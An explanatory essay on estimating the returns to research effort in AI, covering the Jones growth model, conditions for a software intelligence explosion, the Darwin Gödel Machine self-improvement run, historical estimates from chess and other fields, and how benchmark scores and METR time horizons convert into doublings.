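# Estimating Returns to Research Effort from Agent Self-Improvement Experiments

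## The returns parameter and a self-improvement run

The returns to research effort, written r, is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of the research behind it. Economists developed the measure to study progress in fields such as farming, medicine and computer hardware. It matters for AI because AI systems now do a growing part of the research that improves them. If they did all of it, every gain in efficiency would also enlarge the research workforce, and whether progress then sped up or died away would depend on r. Forecasters use the term "software intelligence explosion" for a self-sustaining acceleration of this kind that happens while computing hardware and the number of human researchers stay constant.

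Most evidence on r comes from the record of human research, but since 2025 self-improvement runs have seemed to offer another source. In these runs, an agent repeatedly proposes changes to an agent's code, usually its own, and the experimenters' software tests each new version and uses the scores to decide which versions to keep. (An agent is a language model plus its scaffold, meaning the code, prompts and tools around the model that let it act.) Scores rise during these runs, sometimes steeply, and the curve resembles a small-scale version of the feedback that interests forecasters. Whether the curve can be used to predict if AI progress would feed on itself depends on what r means in its equation and on what happens between one point on the curve and the next.

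### The Jones model

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input limits progress. Each machine could still design a better one, but each step could take longer than the one before.

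Weighing these forces against each other requires an equation, and the usual one comes from growth economics. Models from around 1990 implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted this, and proposed a modified model that fit the record. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, used formal modelling of this general kind to study how quickly AI would improve as it approached and passed human level. His model also covered hardware research, growing spending on compute and partial automation. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code for the model and built a public website for it, which the group describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

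The Jones model itself is one line:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology. For AI software, it usually stands for efficiency, the output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do. Cunningham and colleagues define it through training, so A doubles when reaching a given level of performance takes half as much compute. By one simple version of their measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold, or about nine and a half doublings. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises.

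R is research effort at a given moment, such as the number of researchers or the amount of AI labour doing their job. The constant δ converts effort into progress and sets the units, but it doesn't affect whether growth accelerates.

The exponent λ determines how much faster research goes when more people work at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. At λ = 0.5, doubling them multiplies the pace by only 1.41, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes". They call λ an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in an input.

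The exponent β governs how quickly further progress gets harder. Its effect is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the pace into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

With a constant research staff, every doubling of A halves the growth rate if β = 1 and cuts it to 71% of its previous value if β = 0.5. Growth slows because the easy discoveries are gone, so the same staff needs longer to make the next one of equal size.

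If the research staff grows at a steady rate, A also settles into steady growth once R^λ and A^β are growing at the same rate. A then grows λ/β times as fast as R, and the ratio λ/β is r. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2, and each doubling of research effort goes with two doublings of efficiency. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives this derivation and traces the name "returns to research effort" to 2020 work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

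The ratio r can also be interpreted in a way that is more useful for short experiments, where growth has no time to become steady. When λ = 1, A^β rises linearly with the total research done so far. Each doubling of that total, including research done before measurement began, therefore produces 1/β doublings of A, and 1/β is equal to r in this case.

### When AI does the research

So far R has come from outside the equation, because the researchers were human. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that AI does all the research and that the stock of compute stays the same. If A measures how efficiently a finished system runs, then doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so R = kA for some constant k.

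If A measures training efficiency, the step is harder to justify. More efficient training gives a more capable system for the same compute, rather than more copies, where capability means the range or difficulty of tasks that AI can do at all. Chan and colleagues therefore assume that the gain in capability is worth a proportional gain in the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that with A as efficiency, the equation describes a labour explosion, in which the number of workers grows but their ability stays constant. He says it therefore gives something like a lower bound, since the workers could also work on making AI smarter.

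Putting kA in the place of R gives

dA/dt = δ (kA)^λ A^(1−β) = c A^(1+λ−β)

where c collects the constants. Dividing by A once more:

growth rate of A = c A^(λ−β)

The sign of the exponent λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as A rises. The growth rate increases if λ exceeds β, falls if β exceeds λ, and stays constant if they are equal, which gives exponential growth. Since r is λ/β, the condition for acceleration is r > 1. Doubling A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ, but the remaining problems also become harder by a factor of 2^β, so the growth rate rises only if 2^λ is larger than 2^β.

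Cunningham and colleagues reach the same threshold by adding up elasticities. Technology acts on its own progress directly, with elasticity 1 − β, and through the AI workforce, with elasticity λ. Growth accelerates by itself when the sum exceeds 1. The direct effect alone cannot do it so long as β is positive, which is why a constant staff of human researchers never produces an explosion in this model. (A reader going from one paper to the next should know that Ord writes r for the sum, 1 + λ − β. His threshold is also 1, but the values differ: λ = 1 and β = 0.5 give 1.5 in his notation and 2 in the notation used here.)

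Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, write the same factor in terms of r; when λ is 1, it becomes 2^(1/r − 1). The table gives examples for three values of r, with λ = 1 and a first doubling time of twelve months, chosen only to make the arithmetic concrete.

| | r = 2 (β = 0.5) | r = 1 (β = 1) | r = 0.5 (β = 2) |
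| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 0.71 | 1 | 2 |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3 months | 12 months | 16 years |
| Ten doublings in all | 40 months | 10 years | 1,023 years |

At r = 0.5 progress never stops, but it soon becomes too slow to matter within a human lifetime. At r = 2 the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, making A infinite. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes this will happen. The equation must stop fitting reality before then, and he gives one reason why: improving a system and putting the improved system to work takes time. If that time has a minimum, however small, A can grow faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite.

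### What r leaves open

An r above 1 gives the direction of change. It does not say how fast progress will go or where it will end.

The worked example of Chan and colleagues can be used to test the first point. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of published estimates for three fields of AI research, so r is about 1.39. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 is strange, because it means that twice as many researchers working side by side get more than twice as much done, the reverse of stepping on toes. If λ is 1 instead and r stays at 1.39, β has to be 0.72 and each doubling takes 82% as long as the last. The growth rate then takes about 23 months to reach ten times its starting value, half a year longer than in the first calculation,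 even though r is the same.

The speed of software progress also depends on its starting pace. Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens once AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. They assume that software progress immediately jumps to between 2 and 32 times its recent pace, with a median of 8. This jump is separate from r, which only determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down.

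How far progress goes depends on the room left for improvement. No software can be infinitely efficient, so r must eventually fall below 1, as Chan and colleagues note. Davidson and Houlden model this by lowering r a little with every doubling, until it reaches zero at a ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the starting level. With their median starting value of r = 1.2 and a ceiling 10 orders of magnitude away (about 33 doublings), r drops below 1 after five or six doublings, and progress slows over the remaining five-sixths. Across the full range of their assumptions, they estimate about a 60% chance of a software intelligence explosion that compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of one that compresses more than ten years. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures.

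The assumption that compute stays fixed can by itself move r across the threshold. Research requires compute for experiments as well as thinking, so Davidson and Houlden multiply λ by the weight of thinking in research when compute does not grow. If λ is 1, β is 0.5 and that weight is 0.5, r falls from 2 to 1 and the acceleration disappears.

The value of r matters a great deal, and so do small errors in it. Historical estimates mostly have ranges that include values both above and below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* interprets the historical evidence as favourable to acceleration. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds that good estimates for frontier AI are hard to obtain and that the evidence is inconclusive, but it still advises preparing for the fast case. Self-improvement runs are appealing largely because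 they offer a direct experiment.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known of these runs, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), is named after a thought experiment by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. His "Gödel machine" is a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Nobody can supply such proofs for practical software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead. It changes its code, measures the result, and builds on the changes that work.

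The experiment began with a simple coding agent so that any improvement would be easy to see. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a language model Anthropic released in 2024. Its scaffold had two tools. One ran shell commands, and the other displayed files and could change a file only by overwriting all of it. The main test was a version of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, in which human reviewers had checked that the problems were solvable. The agent receives the project's code and a description of the problem, edits the code, and scores a point if hidden tests pass.

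An archive holds every working agent that the run has produced, at the outset only the original one. Each iteration starts with the choice of a parent from this archive. The choice is random, but the odds favour agents that score well and have few offspring. Each agent gets a weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is its benchmark score as a fraction and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children yet is about ten times as likely a parent as an equally childless agent that solves a fifth of them. After nine working children that advantage has all but vanished. No agent short of a perfect score ever drops out of the draw, so the search can return to an old version that once looked unpromising.

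A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses one of the parent's failures. It receives the parent's code, the log of the failed task, the failed solution and the benchmark's hidden tests. Its job is to pick one improvement that would help with coding in general and describe it in the style of a software problem report. The parent gets this report as an ordinary coding task, except that it edits its own code, which produces a child agent. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and code changes by hand and found no sign that showing o1 the hidden tests had led to memorised answers.

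The procedure next tests the child on the benchmark in stages, because testing one agent on 60 tasks costs about $350. The first ten tasks check whether the child can still edit code. In the SWE-bench run, nearly half the children could not, and the procedure discarded them. It tested the rest on 50 more tasks. If a child solved more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the two best in the archive, the procedure tested it on another 140 to get a more reliable score.

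The run produced one new agent in each of its 80 iterations, lasted about two weeks and cost around $22,000. The initial agent solved 20% of its SWE-bench tasks, and by the end the best agent solved 50%. That agent did about as well as the best open-source, human-designed agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but worse than proprietary agents.

The changes behind the rise would be familiar to any programmer. The editing tool gained the ability to show selected lines and replace a single passage. Later agents tried a problem several times, asked a language model to compare the attempts, and submitted the one judged most likely to be correct. They also took earlier failures into account in new attempts. The best agent's ancestors at iterations 4 and 56 scored worse than their own parents, so a procedure that kept only improvements would have discarded them. To test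 how much the archive mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a version without it that always modified the latest working agent, and it ended at 23%. A version that always chose the top scorer as parent reached 39.7%, and a run in which the original agent made all the changes also ended well short of 50%.

A second experiment used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages that mostly require writing a single file. The agents used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the exercises, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still made the changes to the agents' code. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The final score was probably higher on the 50 tasks because the search used them to select the best agent, so part of that agent's improvement there came from luck or overfitting. The full-benchmark figure is therefore the one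 to use. Three repetitions on the 50 tasks averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a gain of roughly this size was not due to chance.

Only the scaffold improved. The language model stayed the same throughout, as did o1 in its role as diagnostician and the rules for the archive and the choice of parents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version might retrain its own model, but they did not attempt it. The run still resembles the loop in the Jones model, since the agent that has just improved may make the next improvement. For the loop to gain strength, better agents must also be better at proposing changes. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the company's own account of the project, treats this as following from the benchmark results, on the grounds that self-improvement is a coding task. Zhang and colleagues are more careful in their paper and list it as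 a key assumption.

The run records the best benchmark score so far at each iteration, which rose from 20% at the start to 50% after 80 iterations. The Jones model relates doublings of software efficiency (A) to doublings of research effort (R). Estimating r from the run would require converting the rise of 30 percentage points into doublings of A, and the 80 attempts at modifying a small Python program into doublings of R, but the experiment doesn't provide either conversion.

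## Estimates of the returns from historical data

The history of software research offers both of the conversions that the Darwin Gödel Machine run lacks, at least roughly. In some fields, researchers have recorded how much less computing a task takes than it did a decade ago, and publication databases show how many more people have worked on it. The standard way to get r from such records is to divide one growth rate by the other, on the assumption that both are steady:

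r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

In computer vision, the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of researchers publishing in the field doubled about every 13 months. Efficiency therefore doubled about 1.45 times for each doubling of researchers.

These figures come from Erdil and colleagues, whose 2024 survey is the source of most estimates for software. They call dividing the growth rates "naive" and recommend it only for rough work. The method gives the ratio of λ to β but neither value separately. It also assumes that research input caused the growth in efficiency, and it produces an estimate whether or not that is true. The evidence for this assumption can be weak, as it is for the US economy. Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, which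 gives an r of about 0.27. But the two series rose so nearly in step that the 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the whole Jones equation to the data, they could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference.

### Chess and four other fields

The best data on software come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers measure how much each new version improves the engine's play, in points on the Elo scale of chess strength. Doubling an older version's computing time adds about 99 points, so a new version that plays 99 points better has doubled the engine's efficiency. Erdil and colleagues measured research input by the number of tests run each day on the platform where the developers try out proposed changes.

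The 255 observations were enough to fit the Jones equation directly. The estimates are λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so r is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Research input does appear to matter here, since setting λ to zero gives a significantly worse fit, but the estimate is too imprecise to exclude an r above 1.

Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55% a year by its research input growth of 23% gives a ratio of 2.4, far above the estimate of 0.83. If r is 0.83, input growth of 23% can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run, and Stockfish improved almost three times as fast. In the Jones model, this can happen when a project is young, because progress is quick until the easy gains run out. A large jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions, also raised the average growth rate. Most fields of AI are young, so quick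 early gains may make their growth ratios overstate r as well.

For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of authors publishing on the subject, started with a very wide range of possible values for λ and β, and used the growth rate to narrow it.

| Field | Efficiency doubles every | r by simple division | r, median (90% interval) |
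| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether a logical formula can be true) | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |

All four medians are above 1. The last two columns are close partly because Erdil and colleagues chose starting assumptions under which steady growth was the typical outcome, so one column does little to confirm the other. The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, has the weakest support. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time from another paper's conclusion that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, whose efficiency doubles about every two years.

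Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarizes the survey, gives the chess estimate more weight than the other four. It also notes that the threshold of r = 1 does not apply exactly to vision or reinforcement learning, because the vision figures measure the compute needed to train a system rather than run it, and the reinforcement learning figures measure how much practice a system needs.

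### Adjusting the vision estimate

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued for acceleration in Forethought's 2025 paper on automating AI research. They compared the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort in several areas of machine learning and computer science, and estimated r at about 1 to 4. They acknowledged that a fixed stock of compute and the months it takes to train each new model could both stop an explosion. But they replied that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so progress might overcome both obstacles.

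Davidson and Houlden derived the median of 1.2 used in their simulations from this kind of evidence. They started from the vision estimate, which they considered the best available, and corrected it for ways automated AI research would differ from past vision research.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Estimate for training efficiency in vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | More efficient training also yields more capable systems | 2.8 |
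| Multiply by 1.45 | Fine-tuning, scaffolds and prompting add further gains | 4 |
| Cut by a quarter | Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers no longer get ever larger machines, each with its own easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Returns get worse between now and full automation | 1.2 |

They then set the range at a factor of three either side, from 0.4 to 3.6. These steps rely heavily on judgement. The first adjustment, for example, is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The median would be about 1.0 with a factor of 1.7, 1.5 with a factor of 2.5, and 0.6 without the adjustment. A median of 1.2 is therefore weak evidence that r is above 1, and Davidson and Houlden's wide range is more informative than its centre.

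The downward adjustment to estimated returns for compute is surprisingly small. Davidson and Houlden argue that the experiments that matter most need roughly as much compute as training a leading model. Since leading models have grown along with the supply of compute, laboratories can't run more of these experiments than before. If past progress didn't depend on running a growing number of them, holding that number constant in future should slow progress only slightly.

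### Compute as a second input

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, reached a much larger cut. One of their estimates is for language models and treats research input as a combination of staff and compute, using OpenAI's figures since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They express growth in natural logarithms, so a rate of 1.1 means that a quantity triples each year. Their inputs are:

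- efficiency growth of 1.1, a factor of 3.0 a year
- compute growth of 1.3, a factor of 3.7 a year
- staff growth of 0.85, a factor of 2.3 a year

To combine compute and staff, they needed a weight for each. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should equal its elasticity. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which puts the share of compute at 59%. A calculation that includes shares granted to staff but leaves out people who don't do research gives about 75%. Ho and Whitfill took the average, 0.67. Research input then grew at

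0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

and r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96.

That value describes a world in which compute and staff both grow. In a software intelligence explosion only the labour grows. The consequences depend on how the two inputs combine. As a baseline, Ho and Whitfill used the Cobb-Douglas form, a standard equation in economics that multiplies the inputs together after raising each to the power of its weight:

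R = K^0.67 L^0.33

where K is compute and L is labour. Doubling both doubles R, but doubling L alone multiplies R by only 2^0.33, or 1.26. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, but effective research input rises by only a third of a doubling. The relevant returns are therefore a third of r, about 0.32, and progress slows down.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated returns using the number of published papers as the input, and found central values of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. Cutting these by two-thirds also brings them below 1. With their growth rates for OpenAI, growth would accelerate only if the weight of compute were below about 0.16, which is far lower than the budget suggests.

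Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 already includes labour's limited weight in research, so this correction should not be applied to it again. The two calculations differ in their assumptions about the past. Ho and Whitfill credit much of the progress to rapidly growing compute, so removing that growth makes a large difference. Davidson and Houlden think the supply of the most important experiments hardly grew, so removing its growth makes less difference.

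The Cobb-Douglas form also fixes the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at exactly 1. This elasticity measures how well labour can substitute for compute, and is defined as the percentage by which compute per worker rises when wages rise by one percent relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what other values would imply in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

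If the elasticity is above 1, a large enough AI workforce can make up for fixed compute, for instance by designing experiments better or choosing them more carefully. The condition for an explosion is then r > 1, with no downward adjustment to r. If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute caps effective research input, however many AI researchers there are. Growth can then accelerate only if β is negative, meaning that discoveries get easier as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

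Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff in those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these data give an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute substitute for each other easily. But the leading models also grew, so an experiment at close to their scale became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of such experiments it could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

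The same observations therefore support opposite conclusions, and there are arguments for each. Controlling for the size of training runs completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. But the data for the second estimate are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of possible frontier experiments constant, even though that number is supposed to be an input to the second estimate. Taken literally, an elasticity of zero would also mean that years of rapid hiring did nothing to speed up progress once experiments were the limit, which is hard to believe.

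Whitfill and Wu established that the answer depends on which kind of compute limits research, but they could not determine which kind does. Experiments may not be the only bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues also list compute for training and for running AI researchers as inputs that could run short.

### Separate returns for efficiency and capability

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to another simplification in the Jones model, which treats research effort as a single quantity. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo the best AI researcher in the world, and that enough copies of a weak AI could always replace a stronger one. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do, and defines capability as the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency includes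 doing those tasks better as well as more cheaply. The model holds the number of human researchers and the compute for running AI researchers fixed.

Each kind of progress has its own returns:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

When the overall level of technology A rises by one percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ percent. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, lies between 0 and 1, so extra work on one task only partly compensates for neglect of another. Growth keeps accelerating only if both returns exceed 1, and the lower of the two determines the pace of growth in the long run.

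Efficiency is not enough, because people still have to do the research tasks that AI can't. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and its labour on them becomes unlimited. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, total research output can rise to only about six times what the people could produce alone. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times. Capability has to keep improving to raise this ceiling. The capability returns measure how many times capability doubles for each doubling of research input.

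Greater capability alone does not sustain progress either. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same compute has to cover more work. The AI workforce, measured by what it can produce, stays the same size while the remaining problems get harder, so progress slows as it does with a fixed staff of human researchers.

Tadepalli estimated the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies. For efficiency, he took a weighted average of four annual growth rates, measured in natural logarithms. He gave half the weight to the measure closest to what his model requires, the fall in the compute needed to run a model at a given score on graduate-level science questions, which gives a rate of 1.17. He split the other half equally among estimates of 0.99 for training language models, 0.92 for computer vision,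 and 0.09 for language model improvements that work equally well at any scale. The average is 0.92. Staff grew at 0.86, so the estimated returns are 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

The fourth source gives such a low rate because most algorithmic gains between 2012 and 2023 depended on scale. Of a total gain of 6,930-fold, all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefits grow with model size. If such gains stop when compute stops growing, 0.09 is the relevant rate and the efficiency returns are only about 0.1. Using the first source alone would give returns of 1.36. The central estimate is just above the threshold largely because of how Tadepalli weighted these conflicting estimates.

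Capability was harder to measure because no one has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli used results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Since 2023 this length has doubled every 131 days. To convert task length into the share of research that AI can do, Tadepalli used METR's test tasks to estimate how working hours divide between short and long tasks. He found that each doubling of the length lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still requires people. He attributed 46% of the trend to better software and the rest to more compute, which gave capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

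This is well above 1, but the conversion rests on little data. Only 15 tasks with measured human times took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli included tasks from one hour upwards, the estimated share of work that AI takes over with each doubling fell to about 30%, which would lower the capability returns to about 1.4. He also had to take σ from models of the wider economy, because no one has estimated it for AI research.

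To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges of his inputs. In 49% of them, both capability and efficiency improved fast enough for an explosion. In 37% only capability did, in 7% only efficiency did, and in the remaining 7% neither did. He does not regard 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges cover only the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it had the lower returns in 80% of draws. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

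Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out experimental compute. Its effect could be larger than that of anything he varied. Replacing staff growth with Ho and Whitfill's combined input growth of 1.15 lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8, and holding compute fixed under their Cobb-Douglas assumption lowers them further, to about 0.27. The 49% therefore holds only if experiments are not a serious bottleneck.

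### Problems with the records

All these estimates depend on knowing how much research went into the progress. Ho and Whitfill see spillovers between fields as one of the main difficulties in measuring this. Language models, for instance, use residual connections, which let information bypass layers of a neural network and owe much to computer vision research. Counting only papers on language would leave out that work, and counting staff and compute at AI companies leaves out the academic research the companies draw on.

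Including more of the outside work would probably raise r, because academic research has grown more slowly than the leading companies. Staff at those companies more than doubled each year, but Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year. Using the sector-wide figure would raise his estimate of efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 4.4. However, the broader count isn't obviously better, because much of the wider sector may contribute nothing to frontier models.

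The measures of output have a different weakness. For most fields of AI, researchers have only an average growth rate of efficiency over several years. Ho and Whitfill therefore had to assume steady progress, although the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped it up. An average also can't show whether progress responded when research input rose faster or slower than usual. The chess data were valuable because they included this information.

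Even with better records, extrapolation would remain a problem. Jones designed his equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so with enough of them it predicts almost any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

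Ho and Whitfill concluded that further analysis of existing data would add little and called for experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. But they doubted experiments would settle the question, partly because testing whether an idea works at the largest scale can require as much compute as training a leading model.

One reader of their essay doubted the approach. He found it hard to imagine useful data that ordinary machine-learning research was not already producing, and suggested studying the tasks that AI would have to take over and what prevents it from doing so, such as its need for large amounts of data, its difficulty with unfamiliar situations and its inability to keep learning on the job. These obstacles bear mainly on Tadepalli's capability returns. Studying them would not show how much a given amount of research improves efficiency, which is the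 larger uncertainty in his model and the one that a controlled experiment could address most directly.

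## Measuring output: benchmark scores and doublings of capability

A controlled experiment can measure how much research improves efficiency only if its results can be converted into doublings. Self-improvement runs mostly report the percentage of benchmark tasks that an agent solves, and a percentage has no natural doubling. An agent that solves 20% of the tasks can double its score to 40% and then to 80%, but not a third time, because scores can't exceed 100%.

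The Darwin Gödel Machine's solve rate rose from 20% to 50%, and the number of doublings this represents depends on the metric. The solve rate itself grew by a factor of 2.5, or 1.32 doublings. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose from 0.25 to 1, which is 2 doublings. The failure rate fell from 80% to 50%, which is 0.68 halvings. Switching from the failure rate to the odds therefore roughly triples any estimate of r, however much effort grew. If effort had doubled once, r would be 1.32, 2 or 0.68, and only the first two are above the threshold for acceleration.

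The method of counting also changes the shape of the curve. Suppose a later run added another 30 points:

| Measure | From 20% to 50% | From 50% to 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doublings of the solve rate | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| Doublings of the odds | 2 | 2 |
| Halvings of the failure rate | 0.68 | 1.32 |

The rate of progress falls by about half in the first row, stays constant in the second and nearly doubles in the third. All three rows describe the same scores correctly. The solve rate suits a customer who pays for each solved task, and the failure rate suits an engineer who has to fix whatever the agent gets wrong. None of the three measures is output per unit of compute, which A usually stands for in the Jones model.

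The size of each step also depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. If 30 of 100 tasks require replacing a single passage in a file, one new editing tool could add 30 points. On a benchmark with three such tasks, the same tool would add three.

### METR's time horizon

METR designed its time horizon partly to get around these limits. David Rein, who helped develop it, explained in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the tasks in a typical benchmark are similar in difficulty. AI systems therefore soon go from failing most of them to solving nearly all, and no single benchmark can track progress for many years. METR instead collected tasks that take people anywhere from a few seconds to many hours, and measured each task's difficulty by that time.

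Version 1.1 of the collection has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or longer, according to METR (2026). Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. For 29% of the tasks these times were missing or unreliable, so METR used an expert's estimate. Each AI system then attempts every task about eight times. A note on modelling assumptions by METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results, which can be written as

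p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t. The exponent b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the AI succeeds half the time.

Under this formula, the same improvement can raise scores by very different amounts depending on task length. If b = 1 and the horizon doubles from one hour to two, the success rate rises from 92% to 96% on five-minute tasks, from 50% to 67% on one-hour tasks, and from 11% to 20% on eight-hour tasks. The odds of success double in all three cases, so they are the right measure when every task has the same length. But if half of a benchmark's tasks take five minutes and half take eight hours, its overall score rises only from 52% to 58%, and the odds calculated from that score grow by 0.37 doublings instead of one.

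Experimenters could report a horizon for a self-improvement run if they knew how long each benchmark task takes people. They might not need the result of every attempt, since the essay *How to game the METR plot* recovers METR's trend from each model's overall accuracy, the distribution of task lengths and a fixed value for the steepness of the curve. Without human times for their own benchmark, they would have to use METR's tasks, which would take about 1,800 attempts for every version of the agent, at eight attempts per task.

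An AI with a four-hour time horizon isn't necessarily twice as good at anything as one with a two-hour horizon, even though human time has a true zero and a four-hour task is therefore twice as long as a two-hour task. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, or 3.3 doublings. An estimate of r based on the horizon would be higher for an agent that started in that range. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to expect a steady relationship between human time and difficulty for tasks longer than those tested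 so far.

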